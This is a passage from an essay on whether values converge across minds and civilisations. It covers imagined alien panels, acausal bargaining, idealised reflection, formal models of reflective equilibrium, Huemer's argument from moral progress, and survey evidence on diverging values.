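Wei Dai thought some civilisations might not consider stealing bad. When he writes software with AI agents, he often shuts one down and gives its resources to another without asking permission. He imagined a civilisation of countless agents that all serve one superintelligence, which took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. Such a civilisation might think stealing is good, because asking permission wastes resources, or might have no use for the concept of stealing. In his view, "stealing is bad" matters to us because we can't avoid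 having different values and because taking things by force has limited benefits.

Critch replied in part that if the central mind is constantly redirecting its parts, it makes more sense to treat the whole system as a single agent, which can't steal from itself. He also denied choosing the example because humans care about theft. He said that while working on a mathematical description of agents, he had noticed that wherever agents last, others tend to respect their boundaries. He then looked for an English word for taking things across a boundary. He said he had only stipulated that the civilisations were all answering the question, not argued that real ones would ask it.

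This is a fair defence of the argument, but it makes the conclusion less useful to someone who expects values to converge. We could ask an imaginary panel of aliens thousands of questions and get a definite answer to each, even if no alien had ever cared about any of the questions.

The answer also depends on who is on the panel. A Parisian who read the essay thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he put the puzzle to Google's Gemini, it answered the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Critch would let the population help define itself. He would start with any broad mix of minds, ask each what it considers a representative mix, average their answers, and repeat the process with the new mix. He suspects that "stealing is bad" would win at every stage.

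Another reader worried that self-centred minds would take over. Suppose half the minds are open and believe the population is half open and half self-centred, while the self-centred half believe everyone is like them. The average of their answers is 25% open and 75% self-centred. If nobody's opinion changes, the next round gives 12.5% and 87.5%, and eventually almost no open minds are left. Critch replied that self-centredness doesn't help civilisations grow, since their members need to know that others exist and do useful things. That is a reason to expect few self-centred minds at the start, but in this example the open share halves every round, so they would take over even if they started at 1%.

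The panel might also ignore those with no power. One reader suggested that the expected answer to "May the powerful exploit helpless sentient beings?" is yes. Critch guessed that it is no, because sentient beings would want insurance in case they became helpless themselves. This reasoning could work between civilisations that might one day decline, but it gives chickens less protection because farmers don't expect to become chickens.

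Oliver Habryka asked why he should care about the panel's answer. He suspected that most minds, if asked whether to follow their own morality or the cosmic answer, would say their own. Critch largely agreed, claiming only that the cosmic answer is worth considering, for example because we might meet other civilisations or because someone outside our world might be watching how we behave.

### The coalition with the most influence

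A bolder theory is that something is ethical because distant minds jointly favour it. davidad, a programme director at the research agency ARIA, holds this view and discusses it with Vals in their 2026 dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*.

davidad starts from the view that every mathematically consistent universe exists, though some have more weight, or "reality-juice", than others. In his view, a universe gains weight when minds elsewhere choose to simulate it. Those minds favour universes whose inhabitants would favour them in return, much as websites used to link to one another to rise in search results. He believes that one coalition of such minds is the largest, and that the ethical ways of being are those it likes to simulate and embody.

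From this he infers some features of what the coalition favours:

- It must be easy to work out, because the members can't confer.
- It must benefit everyone involved, because nobody can send an invasion force to a world they can't reach.
- It must welcome diversity, because a coalition that accepts more kinds of mind can draw on more worlds.
- It must combine information from different worlds, because there is no point in simulating a world and ignoring what happens there. Aliens who simulated ours might discover whole forms of art that they would never have invented.

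davidad concludes that the good is roughly a kind of flourishing in which minds explore many possible futures and learn from one another. He thinks careful human reflection would lead there too, even though people would take different paths, and he is hopeful that current language models are already heading the same way.

This would be very strong convergence, but the theory has large gaps. A commenter called it "only a promissory note" and asked how robust the definition of the largest coalition is, and whether the coalition's aims are compatible with human flourishing in the near term. The first question is especially difficult because the coalition's choices help determine its size. Suppose some minds simulate worlds full of variety and others simulate worlds of perfect order. Each group adds weight to worlds like its own, so both might last indefinitely, and which was larger could depend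 on how they started.

The argument that everyone must benefit is also incomplete, because minds that can't invade another world might still threaten to create things that its inhabitants would hate. Even if there is a single largest coalition, someone could accept that it favours variety and still prefer order. The coalition's size doesn't seem to give that person a reason to change their mind, so davidad needs another one.

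### Shared policy and shared ends

Wei Dai's scheme in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* leaves out such bargains, since a civilisation can keep such a bargain without valuing what the others value. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay likewise objected that acausal trade happens when values *fail* to converge. Cotton-Barratt agreed that a straightforward trade between agents who understand their own values isn't convergence, but wasn't sure that the two are always clearly distinct.

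In principle, we can distinguish a compromise from a change in values by asking what a civilisation would do if it learned that nobody else's choices were linked to its own. The paperclip society would go back to paperclips, while a society that had come to value staples would carry on as before. But a real civilisation might not know what it would do. If it had honoured the compromise for a million years and its original values had been vague, its members might not be able to tell which of their aims began as concessions.

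For some purposes, it hardly matters whether civilisations share values or only bargain their way to a common goal. If every civilisation maximised the same weighted sum of everyone's values, any two with the same resources and knowledge would build the same things. It would then make little difference which of them controlled a galaxy, and this is much of what people hope to get from convergence. But humans who joined such a bargain might fill their own galaxy with things they didn't care about, believing that strangers they could never observe were doing the same for them. Their satisfaction with the result would depend on a disputed decision theory and on guesses about aliens. If they had come to share the aliens' values, they could be satisfied with what they saw in their own galaxy.

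### Bargains that change values

A bargain could change terminal values if civilisations built it into their successors. The paperclip society and the staple society might each create a machine whose only goal is to maximise paperclips and staples together. The machines would then have identical terminal values, and would keep them even if the original argument for cooperating turned out to be wrong.

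The paperclip society has a reason to avoid this. It could instead build a machine that wants only paperclips but understands acausal cooperation. That machine would make staples only as long as doing so made sense. In an ordinary deal, the other side might insist on inspecting the machine's goals, but a partner in another galaxy can't.

On the other hand, a machine that is free to leave the bargain may want to do so if it learns that its own galaxy is unusually rich, because it would then give more than it could expect to receive. If all the richer participants reason this way, the bargain collapses, which all the participants might have wanted to prevent before they knew which of them would be rich. Oesterheld favours decision theories on which an agent should stick to the policy it would have chosen before it knew its own position. An agent that already reasons this way can keep its old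 values and still honour the bargain, but one that doesn't trust itself to do so might have reason to make the compromise its terminal goal.

Values could also change without anyone planning it. Parents might teach their children to respect distant civilisations without explaining the decision theory behind it, until later generations respected them for their own sake. Critch noted in 2023 that evolution and discussion can both turn means into ends, and the reverse. But a few such norms would leave most of what civilisations want unchanged, as a shared respect for promises does.

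Cotton-Barratt also suggests that people might notice what other minds end up aiming for and let that influence their own reflection. This could affect only minds whose ends are still unsettled. For example, humans who were unsure how much art matters might be impressed to learn that nearly every civilisation devotes a tenth of its resources to it. But if those civilisations were making art only as their side of a bargain, their behaviour would show only that *someone* valued art, perhaps just a powerful few. To learn anything about whether art is worth valuing, humans would need to know how much of it those civilisations would have made without anyone to bargain with.

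## Does reflection bring different starting points to one end?

Shared biology, competition and bargaining might give different minds some of the same values, but the convergence thesis relies mainly on reflection. The simplest test is to imagine one person reflecting several times from the same starting point. If that person could reach very different values each time, they would have no single set of values for an alien to share.

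### Three claims that cannot all be true

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a man called Giovanni in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Giovanni finds three claims attractive:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save your expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between these two cases.

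At least one of the claims must be false. Suppose Giovanni considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it contradicts what he already accepts. He then rejects whichever claim he considers last. If he considers the third claim last, he carries on much as before. If he considers the second last, he decides that he should have given away the money he has been spending on clothes. If he considers the first last, he concludes that he may let the child drown.

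Few people reason so crudely. Giovanni could instead compare all three claims and drop the one he finds least convincing, which Carlsmith supposes is the third. The order would then matter only if it affected how convincing he found each claim, which it might. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the writer Lukas Gloor mentions a model in which people become more attached to their principles each time they reach reflective equilibrium given what they know so far.

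Suppose Giovanni's attachment to the three claims starts at 9, 7 and 6. He considers two of them, sees that they fit together, and his attachment to each rises by 2 points. Then he considers the remaining claim and drops whichever of the three he is now least attached to.

| Claims he considers first | Attachment to claims 1, 2 and 3 when he notices the conflict | Claim he drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 11, 9, 6 | 3 |
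| 1 and 3 | 11, 7, 8 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 9, 9, 8 | 3 |

So he always keeps the first claim, but whether he thinks he may buy the suit depends on what he considered first. If each success added 4 points instead of 2, the last claim would lose every time, as it did under the crude method.

### Could people correct for the order of arguments?

A commenter known as Marcello raised this problem for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Working out what people would want after longer reflection requires imagining them hearing arguments in some order, and that order, or even their mood at the time, might affect which arguments they came to trust. In its strongest form, the objection is that the right sequence of arguments could lead people to almost any values.

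One reply is that people would learn about this effect along with everything else. Most people wouldn't like their values to depend on which argument they happened to hear first, so they would keep reflecting until they found values that didn't.

This would work if every order led to the same set of values. Giovanni could become more confident of the first claim, because he keeps it in every row of the table. But he can't work out whether to drop the second claim or the third just by learning that the order affected him. He could go by the number of rows or suspend judgement, and someone just as careful might make the other choice. He would also soon have too many orders to check, since three claims can come in six orders, but 20 can come in more than two billion billion.

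As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This makes order effects less dangerous without reducing them. Other defenders of the proposal accept that careful reflection might reach several different conclusions, and say they would be content with any of them because all would be far better than a world of paperclips. They may be right, but this defense no longer relies on convergence.

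The strongest form of Marcello's objection is probably too strong. It is hard to believe that any sequence of honest arguments would persuade most people to welcome the destruction of all life. The order of the arguments could still greatly affect less extreme conclusions, such as how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

### Which idealised self?

Someone who wants to extrapolate a person's values has to choose what to hold fixed, as well as the order of arguments. If a paperclip maximiser stores its goal separately, engineers can make it cleverer and better informed without changing the goal. Carlsmith points out that humans have no separately stored goal. Our beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are jumbled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into coherent values. If there are no independent moral truths, we have nothing to check the result against.

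*On the limits of idealized values* uses "galaxy Joe", a version of Carlsmith with full information and a galaxy-sized brain, to illustrate the difficulty. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light in intricate patterns. He can't explain why in terms ordinary Joe would understand, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe considers a ridiculously serious mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that his former self can't see, or he may have gone wrong while his brain was growing.

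A smaller change can raise the same doubt. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would consider the novel a kind of brainwashing before reading it, but would think afterwards that it had opened their eyes.

One way to tell insight from manipulation is to ask whether the same method would have worked just as well for any other message. If a speaker can convince people of anything, they have little reason to trust what he convinces them of. But people also grow attached to whichever town and family they have, and hardly anyone considers that brainwashing. The novel might pass this test anyway, since it might work only because of what it is about.

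A contributor to the forum discussion *mahatma armstrong ceved to death* suggests another test for values that have changed through many small steps. The change is acceptable only if the person at the start would eventually be convinced in an argument with the person at the end. This would rule out some gradual drift. However, galaxy Joe would fail just because he can't explain himself, and an eloquent egoist might pass.

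Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. We could specify it without reference to the person's attitudes, perhaps as whatever gives them full information. This would correct Giovanni's factual mistakes, but he doesn't seem to be making any. We could use the person's actual attitudes about how to reflect, but these may conflict just as Giovanni's moral intuitions do. Or we could use the attitudes they would have after idealisation, but this is circular, because we can't know those attitudes until we have chosen a procedure. Carlsmith concludes that people can consult their hypothetical selves but have to decide for themselves how much authority to give them.

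These problems wouldn't matter much if every reasonable procedure led to the same values, so they don't refute convergence. But they make it hard for its defenders to say which reasoner is the ideal one, as it was for Smith with Shinger and Shcanlon.

### Values that reflection leaves open

Gloor imagines a very good opportunity to reflect. You live in a comfortable house by a lake with a superintelligent adviser who knows every school of philosophy. You can also run experiments on copies of yourself in virtual reality. For example, one copy might read Derek Parfit or Peter Singer before reading a blog about rationality, while another reads the blog first.

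If the copies all reached the same values, you could reasonably say you had discovered what you value. If they confidently reached very different ones, Gloor would call your values under-defined, meaning that there is "no uniquely correct way to identify" what you value, even for someone who knows everything about you. Values can be more or less under-defined.

He expects this to be true of many people to some extent, because even setting up the house requires decisions that could affect the result:

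- Years alone might make you lonely and change how you think, but if you invite friends, you may come to share their values.
- The house contains no poverty, illness or factory farms. Someone whose ethics grew out of a desperate wish to stop bad things happening might lose that sense of mission and turn to something more like writing a novel.
- Without rivals to impress, you might think more honestly. On the other hand, the need to get along in ordinary life may be what keeps people from adopting strange and extreme values.
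- The adviser has to word its explanations somehow, and different wordings may persuade you of different things.

You also have to decide when to stop reflecting and start forming convictions, because if you stay completely open-minded, you never settle on anything. If there were moral truths to find, the right time would be when you knew enough to recognize them. Gloor thinks there probably aren't, and that in that case no single time is right for everyone. He concludes that people partly discover their values and partly choose them.

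These are good reasons to think results would vary, but we can't tell from them by how much. Nobody can yet run the experiment on copies of a person. Philosophers have instead written computer programs that follow simplified rules for reaching reflective equilibrium.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turn the method into a search for the highest score. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic and a list of valid arguments connecting them. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts, and its *theory* is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The score of a combination of commitments *C* and theory *T*, for an agent that started with commitments *C*₀, is

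*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> × account(*C*, *T*) + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity(*T*) + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness(*C*, *C*₀)

The three weights add up to 1. Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls when the agent drops or reverses a commitment it started with, but not when it adds a new one.

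The agent first keeps its commitments fixed and looks for the theory that gives the highest score, then keeps that theory fixed and looks for the best commitments. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The process always stops, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many combinations of commitments and theory. The result is a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

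Freivogel (2023) gives a small example in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* An agent starts with three judgements. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. Another bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. One principle is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. It implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and reverses the second judgement.

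Sometimes two ends are equally good. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' cases, an agent starts with five commitments and can choose between two principles that contradict each other. Each principle implies three of the commitments, contradicts one and leaves one unexplained. The two resulting equilibria have the same score, and which one the program reaches depends on random choices it makes along the way. If the agent starts with the opposite view on one of the five commitments, there is only one best end.

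### Do different starting points lead to the same equilibrium?

Freivogel used this model to test how often agents agree. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences and their negations, and gave each set two random collections of starting commitments. This produced 26,000 runs, of which 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. He counted only these, reasoning that an agent that stops short of full equilibrium can still improve.

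The starting point had only one possible end in 10,440 of the 13,621 cases, or 77%. In the rest, random choices between equally good options led to different equilibria. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points had only one possible end, and Freivogel found that the two ends were the same in 648 of these pairs, or 27%.

Partial agreement was more common. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept all of both without contradiction. Among the pairs he compared, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Part of this increase came from agents removing contradictions from their own views rather than moving closer together, since many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves and so couldn't be compatible with any other set. Two agents may also be compatible only because they take positions on different questions. But the agents' average similarity,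 measured separately by comparing them sentence by sentence, also rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

The results depended on the weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Unique end from one start | Same end from two starts | Compatible pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% |

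Agents agreed most when they cared a lot about having a simple, far-reaching theory and little about keeping their original views. Freivogel suggests this is because few theories are both simple and far-reaching, so agents looking for one have fewer ways to differ. But agents were compared only with others that weighted these goals as they did. An agent that prized simplicity and one that prized its original views might agree much less often.

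In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. This fits a remark in the discussion of *mahatma armstrong ceved to death* that reflection might have far fewer satisfactory end points than starting points. However, in all 30 cases, whenever one equilibrium contained a sentence, another contained its negation, so reflection did not settle any question for everyone.

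### Ten agents who rarely agree

Agents in Beisbart and colleagues' model can see every sentence from the beginning. People more often meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone invents a new thought experiment. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model this kind of reflection in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*.

In the model, a string of yes-or-no answers describes each case's features. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the centre and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or move the centre.

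Suppose two agents both accept any case that differs from YYYN in at most one answer. They then meet NYYY, which differs in two, but which both feel they should accept. They can fix this by moving the centre of their rule from YYYN to either YYYY or NYYN. The changes are equally small, and the first agent chooses YYYY while the second chooses NYYN. Next they meet YNYY, about which neither has an intuition. The first agent accepts it because it differs from YYYY in only one answer, while the second rejects it because it differs from NYYN in three. Neither has made a mistake, but they now disagree, and each decision restricts the changes they can make later.

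The simulations used strings of five answers and communities of ten agents that never communicated. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the rules so that every agent would reach an equilibrium of its own. When the agents started with different rules, each community reached close to ten different equilibria on average.

The agents agreed more often when they started with the same rule, but they spread further apart when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. Agents who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than those who usually moved the centre, since there are fewer tolerances to choose from. But some of the agents who changed tolerance became so strict that they accepted no cases.

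Baumgaertner and Lassiter got most of their agents to agree only by giving them the same starting rule, the same habits for resolving conflicts, the same view of which features matter most, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases. Even this didn't guarantee a single equilibrium. Where agents differed, their final rules usually didn't overlap much.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people should find it even harder to agree than their agents did, because they made things easy for the agents. This is doubtful, because their agents never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. That helps them reach an equilibrium, but it probably also makes the effects of chance early decisions permanent. Giovanni can go back and ask whether he dropped the wrong claim. The agents in the other model can revise any commitment at any stage, and from a given starting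 point they usually reached only one end. The models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a mind that could keep every case in view and reopen every decision might be much less path-dependent than people are.

### From simulations to real reflection

One clear example from a simulation is enough to show that following a method correctly doesn't guarantee agreement. If reflective equilibrium leads real minds to the same values, something besides the method must help, such as similar starting points, discussion or moral facts that people can detect.

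The percentages are much less informative. Freivogel's sentences have no content, and his arguments are random, unlike real moral arguments. He also had to use very few sentences. One philosopher's detailed attempt to justify a precautionary principle by this method involved more than 100 sentences, which allows over 10<sup>47</sup> combinations of views. Freivogel expects cases of this size to produce more ties and more possible ends. Freivogel and Cacean later tested four versions of the model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024). The results depended so much on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that they could draw no general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

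Freivogel's model makes agreement easier by having all agents understand the same sentences and accept the same arguments as valid, which we can't assume about aliens. But both models make agreement harder, because each agent thinks alone. Freivogel points out that people who discover a serious disagreement can treat it as a reason to think again. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that agents who shared their views with each other would agree sooner, much as judges do when they follow earlier decisions.

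Discussion of this kind could produce agreement within a civilisation but not between civilisations. If judges in two countries each follow their own country's precedents, the law may become very consistent within each country and still differ between the two. Similarly, civilisations that never met could each settle on whatever their own first influential thinkers happened to say.

### Basins and random walks

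A more hopeful possibility is that human values have a broad basin of attraction. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, although its path depends on where it starts. If moral reflection works like this, small differences in order, mood or procedure will fade as people keep thinking. Some people who accept that values are path-dependent think "true values" can only meaningfully refer to the values in such a basin, and that without one, the question of what we truly value has no definite answer.

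Mistakes are one reason to expect different starting points to converge. Two people with opposed views may both hold false beliefs that they would give up on learning more. A contributor to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that Catholics and hedonistic utilitarians might come much closer on reflection, because Catholicism is false and a mind could go on believing it only by avoiding certain true thoughts. Catholics would expect the utilitarians to change their views more. But if either side is right about the facts, learning them would bring the two closer.

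A contributor to *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, however, suggests that our values are adaptations to our surroundings, including our society. If so, they will keep changing as the surroundings change and never reach a meaningful end point.

Forethought compares reflection to a long walk in which each person's path is at least partly random. Suppose two people start at the same point on a line, and at each stage of reflection each takes one step left or right at random. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between them is about 14 steps after 100 stages and about 141 after 10,000, and it never stops growing.

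Now suppose they are also in a basin, so that before each random step they slide a tenth of the way towards the lowest point. The typical distance between them settles at about 3 steps, however long they walk. Two people who started 1,000 steps apart would be just as close after 100 steps. If they slid only a thousandth of the way each time, the distance would settle at about 32 steps. So reflection that is partly random can still bring distant starting points close together, but not to the same point.

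Forethought doubts that the pull is strong enough, at least if there are no moral truths. People can differ over how to resolve contradictions, how to weigh intuitions against simplicity, which arguments they find persuasive and how far they will move from their original views. These differences resemble the weights in Beisbart and colleagues' model, except that the model gives everyone the same weights. Advanced technology could also make the random steps larger. Some people might stay roughly as they are while others upload their minds, alter them and take advice from differently trained AIs, so two friends who began with almost the same values might end up in different basins.

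## Have human values been converging?

Simulated agents can only suggest how real reflection might go, but there is a long historical record of actual people changing their moral views, often in the same direction. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. Women in most democracies gained the vote during the twentieth century, and the United States repealed its segregation laws in the 1960s. If people in so many places changed their minds in the same way, perhaps something, such as moral truth, is making their views converge.

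### Huemer's argument from moral progress

The philosopher Michael Huemer develops this argument in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He uses "liberalism" to mean the broad view that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. He is replying to philosophers such as Street, who think we can explain our moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true.

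1. Attitudes have become more liberal on at least nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. For example, Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and democracy spread from no countries in 1800 to about half of them.
2. This doesn't look like chance. The changes fit together, have continued in one direction for centuries and have affected nearly every society.
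3. Biological evolution is too slow to explain them. Open racism became unacceptable in the United States within decades, and there is no reason to think that racists were having fewer children.
4. Saying that culture changed only raises the question of why it changed in this way. Perhaps industrial economies had less use for slaves, but then it would be a coincidence that women's suffrage and opposition to torture spread at about the same time.
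5. If liberalism is correct, and people have even a weak ability to recognise moral truths by reasoning, this is the pattern we should expect. So the best explanation is that liberalism is correct.

Huemer compares this to the history of science. Ancient peoples had very different accounts of how the Earth formed, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree.

He also explains how moral truth could affect history without causing anything directly. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its moral mistakes. They tend to argue better than their opponents, and many of them are influential writers, professors or leaders. They rarely see the whole truth. John Locke argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but wouldn't extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further.

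The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks because the nine issues aren't independent. Someone who comes to believe that people are moral equals has a reason to oppose slavery, segregation and colonial rule all at once. The chance that attitudes on all nine would become more liberal is 1 in 512 only if each was equally likely to move either way, regardless of the others. Huemer takes the fact that the changes fit together as evidence against coincidence, but it also means that a single change of outlook could have produced most of them. We would then have only one change to explain, and it might have had an ordinary historical cause.

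### Other explanations of the liberal trend

Forethought suggests three such causes. The first is that liberal values spread in one big wave, and other values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian.

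The second is that liberal societies do better economically under modern conditions. In that case, the trend may not continue if those conditions change, for instance because machines do all the work and human labour loses its economic value.

The third is pressure to conform, which led the Mormon church to give up polygamy. Britain pressed many countries to abolish the slave trade, and Germany and Japan adopted democracy after losing a war. Global trade adds to the pressure, because countries with similar values find it easier to do business and avoid conflict.

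Self-interest may also have contributed. Enslaved people, women without the vote and colonised peoples had obvious reasons to want change, whatever the moral truth was. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas makes self-interest central to his reply to Huemer, although Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that this reply is incomplete. Self-interest can't easily explain why so many people who gained nothing from abolition campaigned for it.

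We can compare Huemer's account with these rivals by looking at victims who can't campaign for themselves. Forethought points out that much past progress came from groups that protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, was slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. If moral progress depended mainly on reformers who could see the truth, we might expect animals to have gained more from it. Huemer could answer that reformers have only recently begun to persuade people about animals, and that the campaign against slavery was once at the same early stage.

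### Do we call it progress because we won?

To call a change progress, we need moral standards as well as facts about what changed (Blog of the APA, 2021). Our standards come from the same history we use them to judge. Values have moved towards modern values by definition, so we should expect modern people to approve of the result. Forethought illustrates this with a quote from Hofstadter, who describes friends watching a sunset from different places on a beach. Each sees a line of glints on the water pointing straight at them, and one feels lucky to be standing in exactly the right spot.

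Huemer replies that the same doubt would apply to science. He believes that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts in his society say so. If he had lived in the Middle Ages, trusting the experts would have led him to believe that imbalances of four bodily fluids caused disease. That doesn't discredit his belief about the Earth, because his society reached it by a reliable method. He thinks it reached its opposition to slavery by a reliable method too.

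It is hard to show that the reformers' moral method is reliable. We can check geologists' methods against one another and against new observations, but it is hard to check the reformers' method except by asking whether we like its results. Huemer has one argument that doesn't depend on showing the method is reliable. Given evolution and group loyalty, we would expect people to think their own group superior and to admire conquest. Liberalism rejects both ideas, so it doesn't look like a product of those biases. This is a good reason to think something else has been at work, but it need not have been moral truth, since trade, self-interest or sympathy could also have worked against the biases.

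Our standards also affect which changes we notice. Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but someone who judged the last two centuries by other standards could find changes for the worse. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, might regret that families became smaller. Forethought estimates that if American women had continued to have at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Utilitarians might also count the growth of imprisonment and resistance to nuclear power as steps backwards. They could be wrong about any of these, but the examples show that the direction of history looks less uniform to people who don't start from liberal values.

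### What surveys have found since 1981

The World Values Survey, which has run in many countries since the early 1980s, sorts values along two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, which give religion a central place, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. As people become richer, better educated and longer-lived, their descendants tend to become more secular and self-expressive. The survey's organisers conclude that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". They also note that countries' positions relative to one another have been remarkably stable.

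If every country's values move in the same direction at the same speed, the differences between countries stay the same, so we have to measure those differences to find out whether values are converging. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev did this in a 2024 study, which Forethought mentions as a reason to doubt that values are converging. They used the survey's data on 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022, and chose 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves. For each question, they calculated the average answer in each country, then used the standard deviation of those averages to measure how far apart the countries were.

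The spread increased over time for 27 of the 40 questions. The overall trend was modest, with a standardised effect of 0.17, but some of the changes were large:

| Question | Increase in spread between countries |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | 42% |

Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who considered obedience important in children fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Others moved in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. But countries in the same region became more alike.

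Huemer is describing a trend over centuries, so these results don't refute him. Perhaps Western countries are changing first on questions such as divorce and homosexuality, and the others will catch up. Most of the increase in spread came in the earlier waves, so the divergence may be slowing. The questionnaire also leaves out issues on which nearly everyone now agrees, such as slavery. And as Forethought notes, the result of any such study depends on which values researchers choose and how they weight them. But if forty years of growing differences are compatible with convergence, the prediction becomes hard to test. The World Values Survey's eighth wave, planned for 2024 to 2026, should help show whether the differences are still growing.

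A newer study, *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026), looks at individuals instead of national averages. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Cindel White, Michael Muthukrishna and their team analysed answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, according to LSE (2026). They report that more educated people around the world have values closer to those of Western countries. People with higher incomes or social status did not show the same pattern, which counts against the idea that prosperity by itself makes people liberal.

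Huemer might take this result as support for his view, since education could help people reason their way to moral truth. But schools and universities may instead be passing on Western culture. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find highly educated people who had little exposure to Western ideas.

### Have philosophers converged?

Professional philosophers have spent years learning to evaluate arguments, so their views may give a better idea of where reflection leads than those of most survey respondents, who have spent little time examining their values. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, about 23% of those invited. On what makes actions right, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology (based on duties and rules) and 31% consequentialism, and some chose more than one. In metaethics,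 62% favoured moral realism and 26% anti-realism.

They also disagreed about ultimate values. When asked what makes a life go well, about 44% chose a list of several objective goods, 16–18% chose the satisfaction of desires, and 11% chose pleasure or other experiences. Many others gave no definite answer.

Some of these philosophers had also answered in 2009, so Bourget and Chalmers could check whether the same people had moved towards agreement:

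| Sole view endorsed | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other, several or no answer | 31.8% | 36.8% |

Eleven years later, support was split more evenly among the three theories. Bourget and Chalmers conclude that philosophers don't often change their views.

The survey also found that the order of questions affected the answers. Some philosophers would not push a man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley. When these philosophers were asked about diverting the trolley onto one person before they saw the bridge case, 84% of those with a definite view said they would divert it. When they saw the bridge case first, only 67% did. So experts are also subject to the kind of path dependence that appears in models of reflection.

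Still, this is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems. Most of the respondents don't specialise in ethics, and philosophers build careers by defending positions that others reject. Eleven years is also very short compared with the reflection that the convergence thesis is about. Philosophers who hold different theories still agree about a great deal else. Huemer observes, for example, that nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in his broad sense.

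Although most people in their society eat meat, 45% of the philosophers favoured vegetarianism or veganism. This partly supports Huemer's idea that reflective people notice their society's mistakes early. But 48% thought eating meat was permissible, so reflection has not settled the question even among philosophers.

### Would a well-informed Roman agree with us?

People who discuss coherent extrapolated volition have debated whether extrapolating the values of ancient Romans would give much the same result as extrapolating ours. Some think it would. On this view, a Roman who fixed his current values forever would regret it once he knew more, like a five-year-old who made a binding choice of career.

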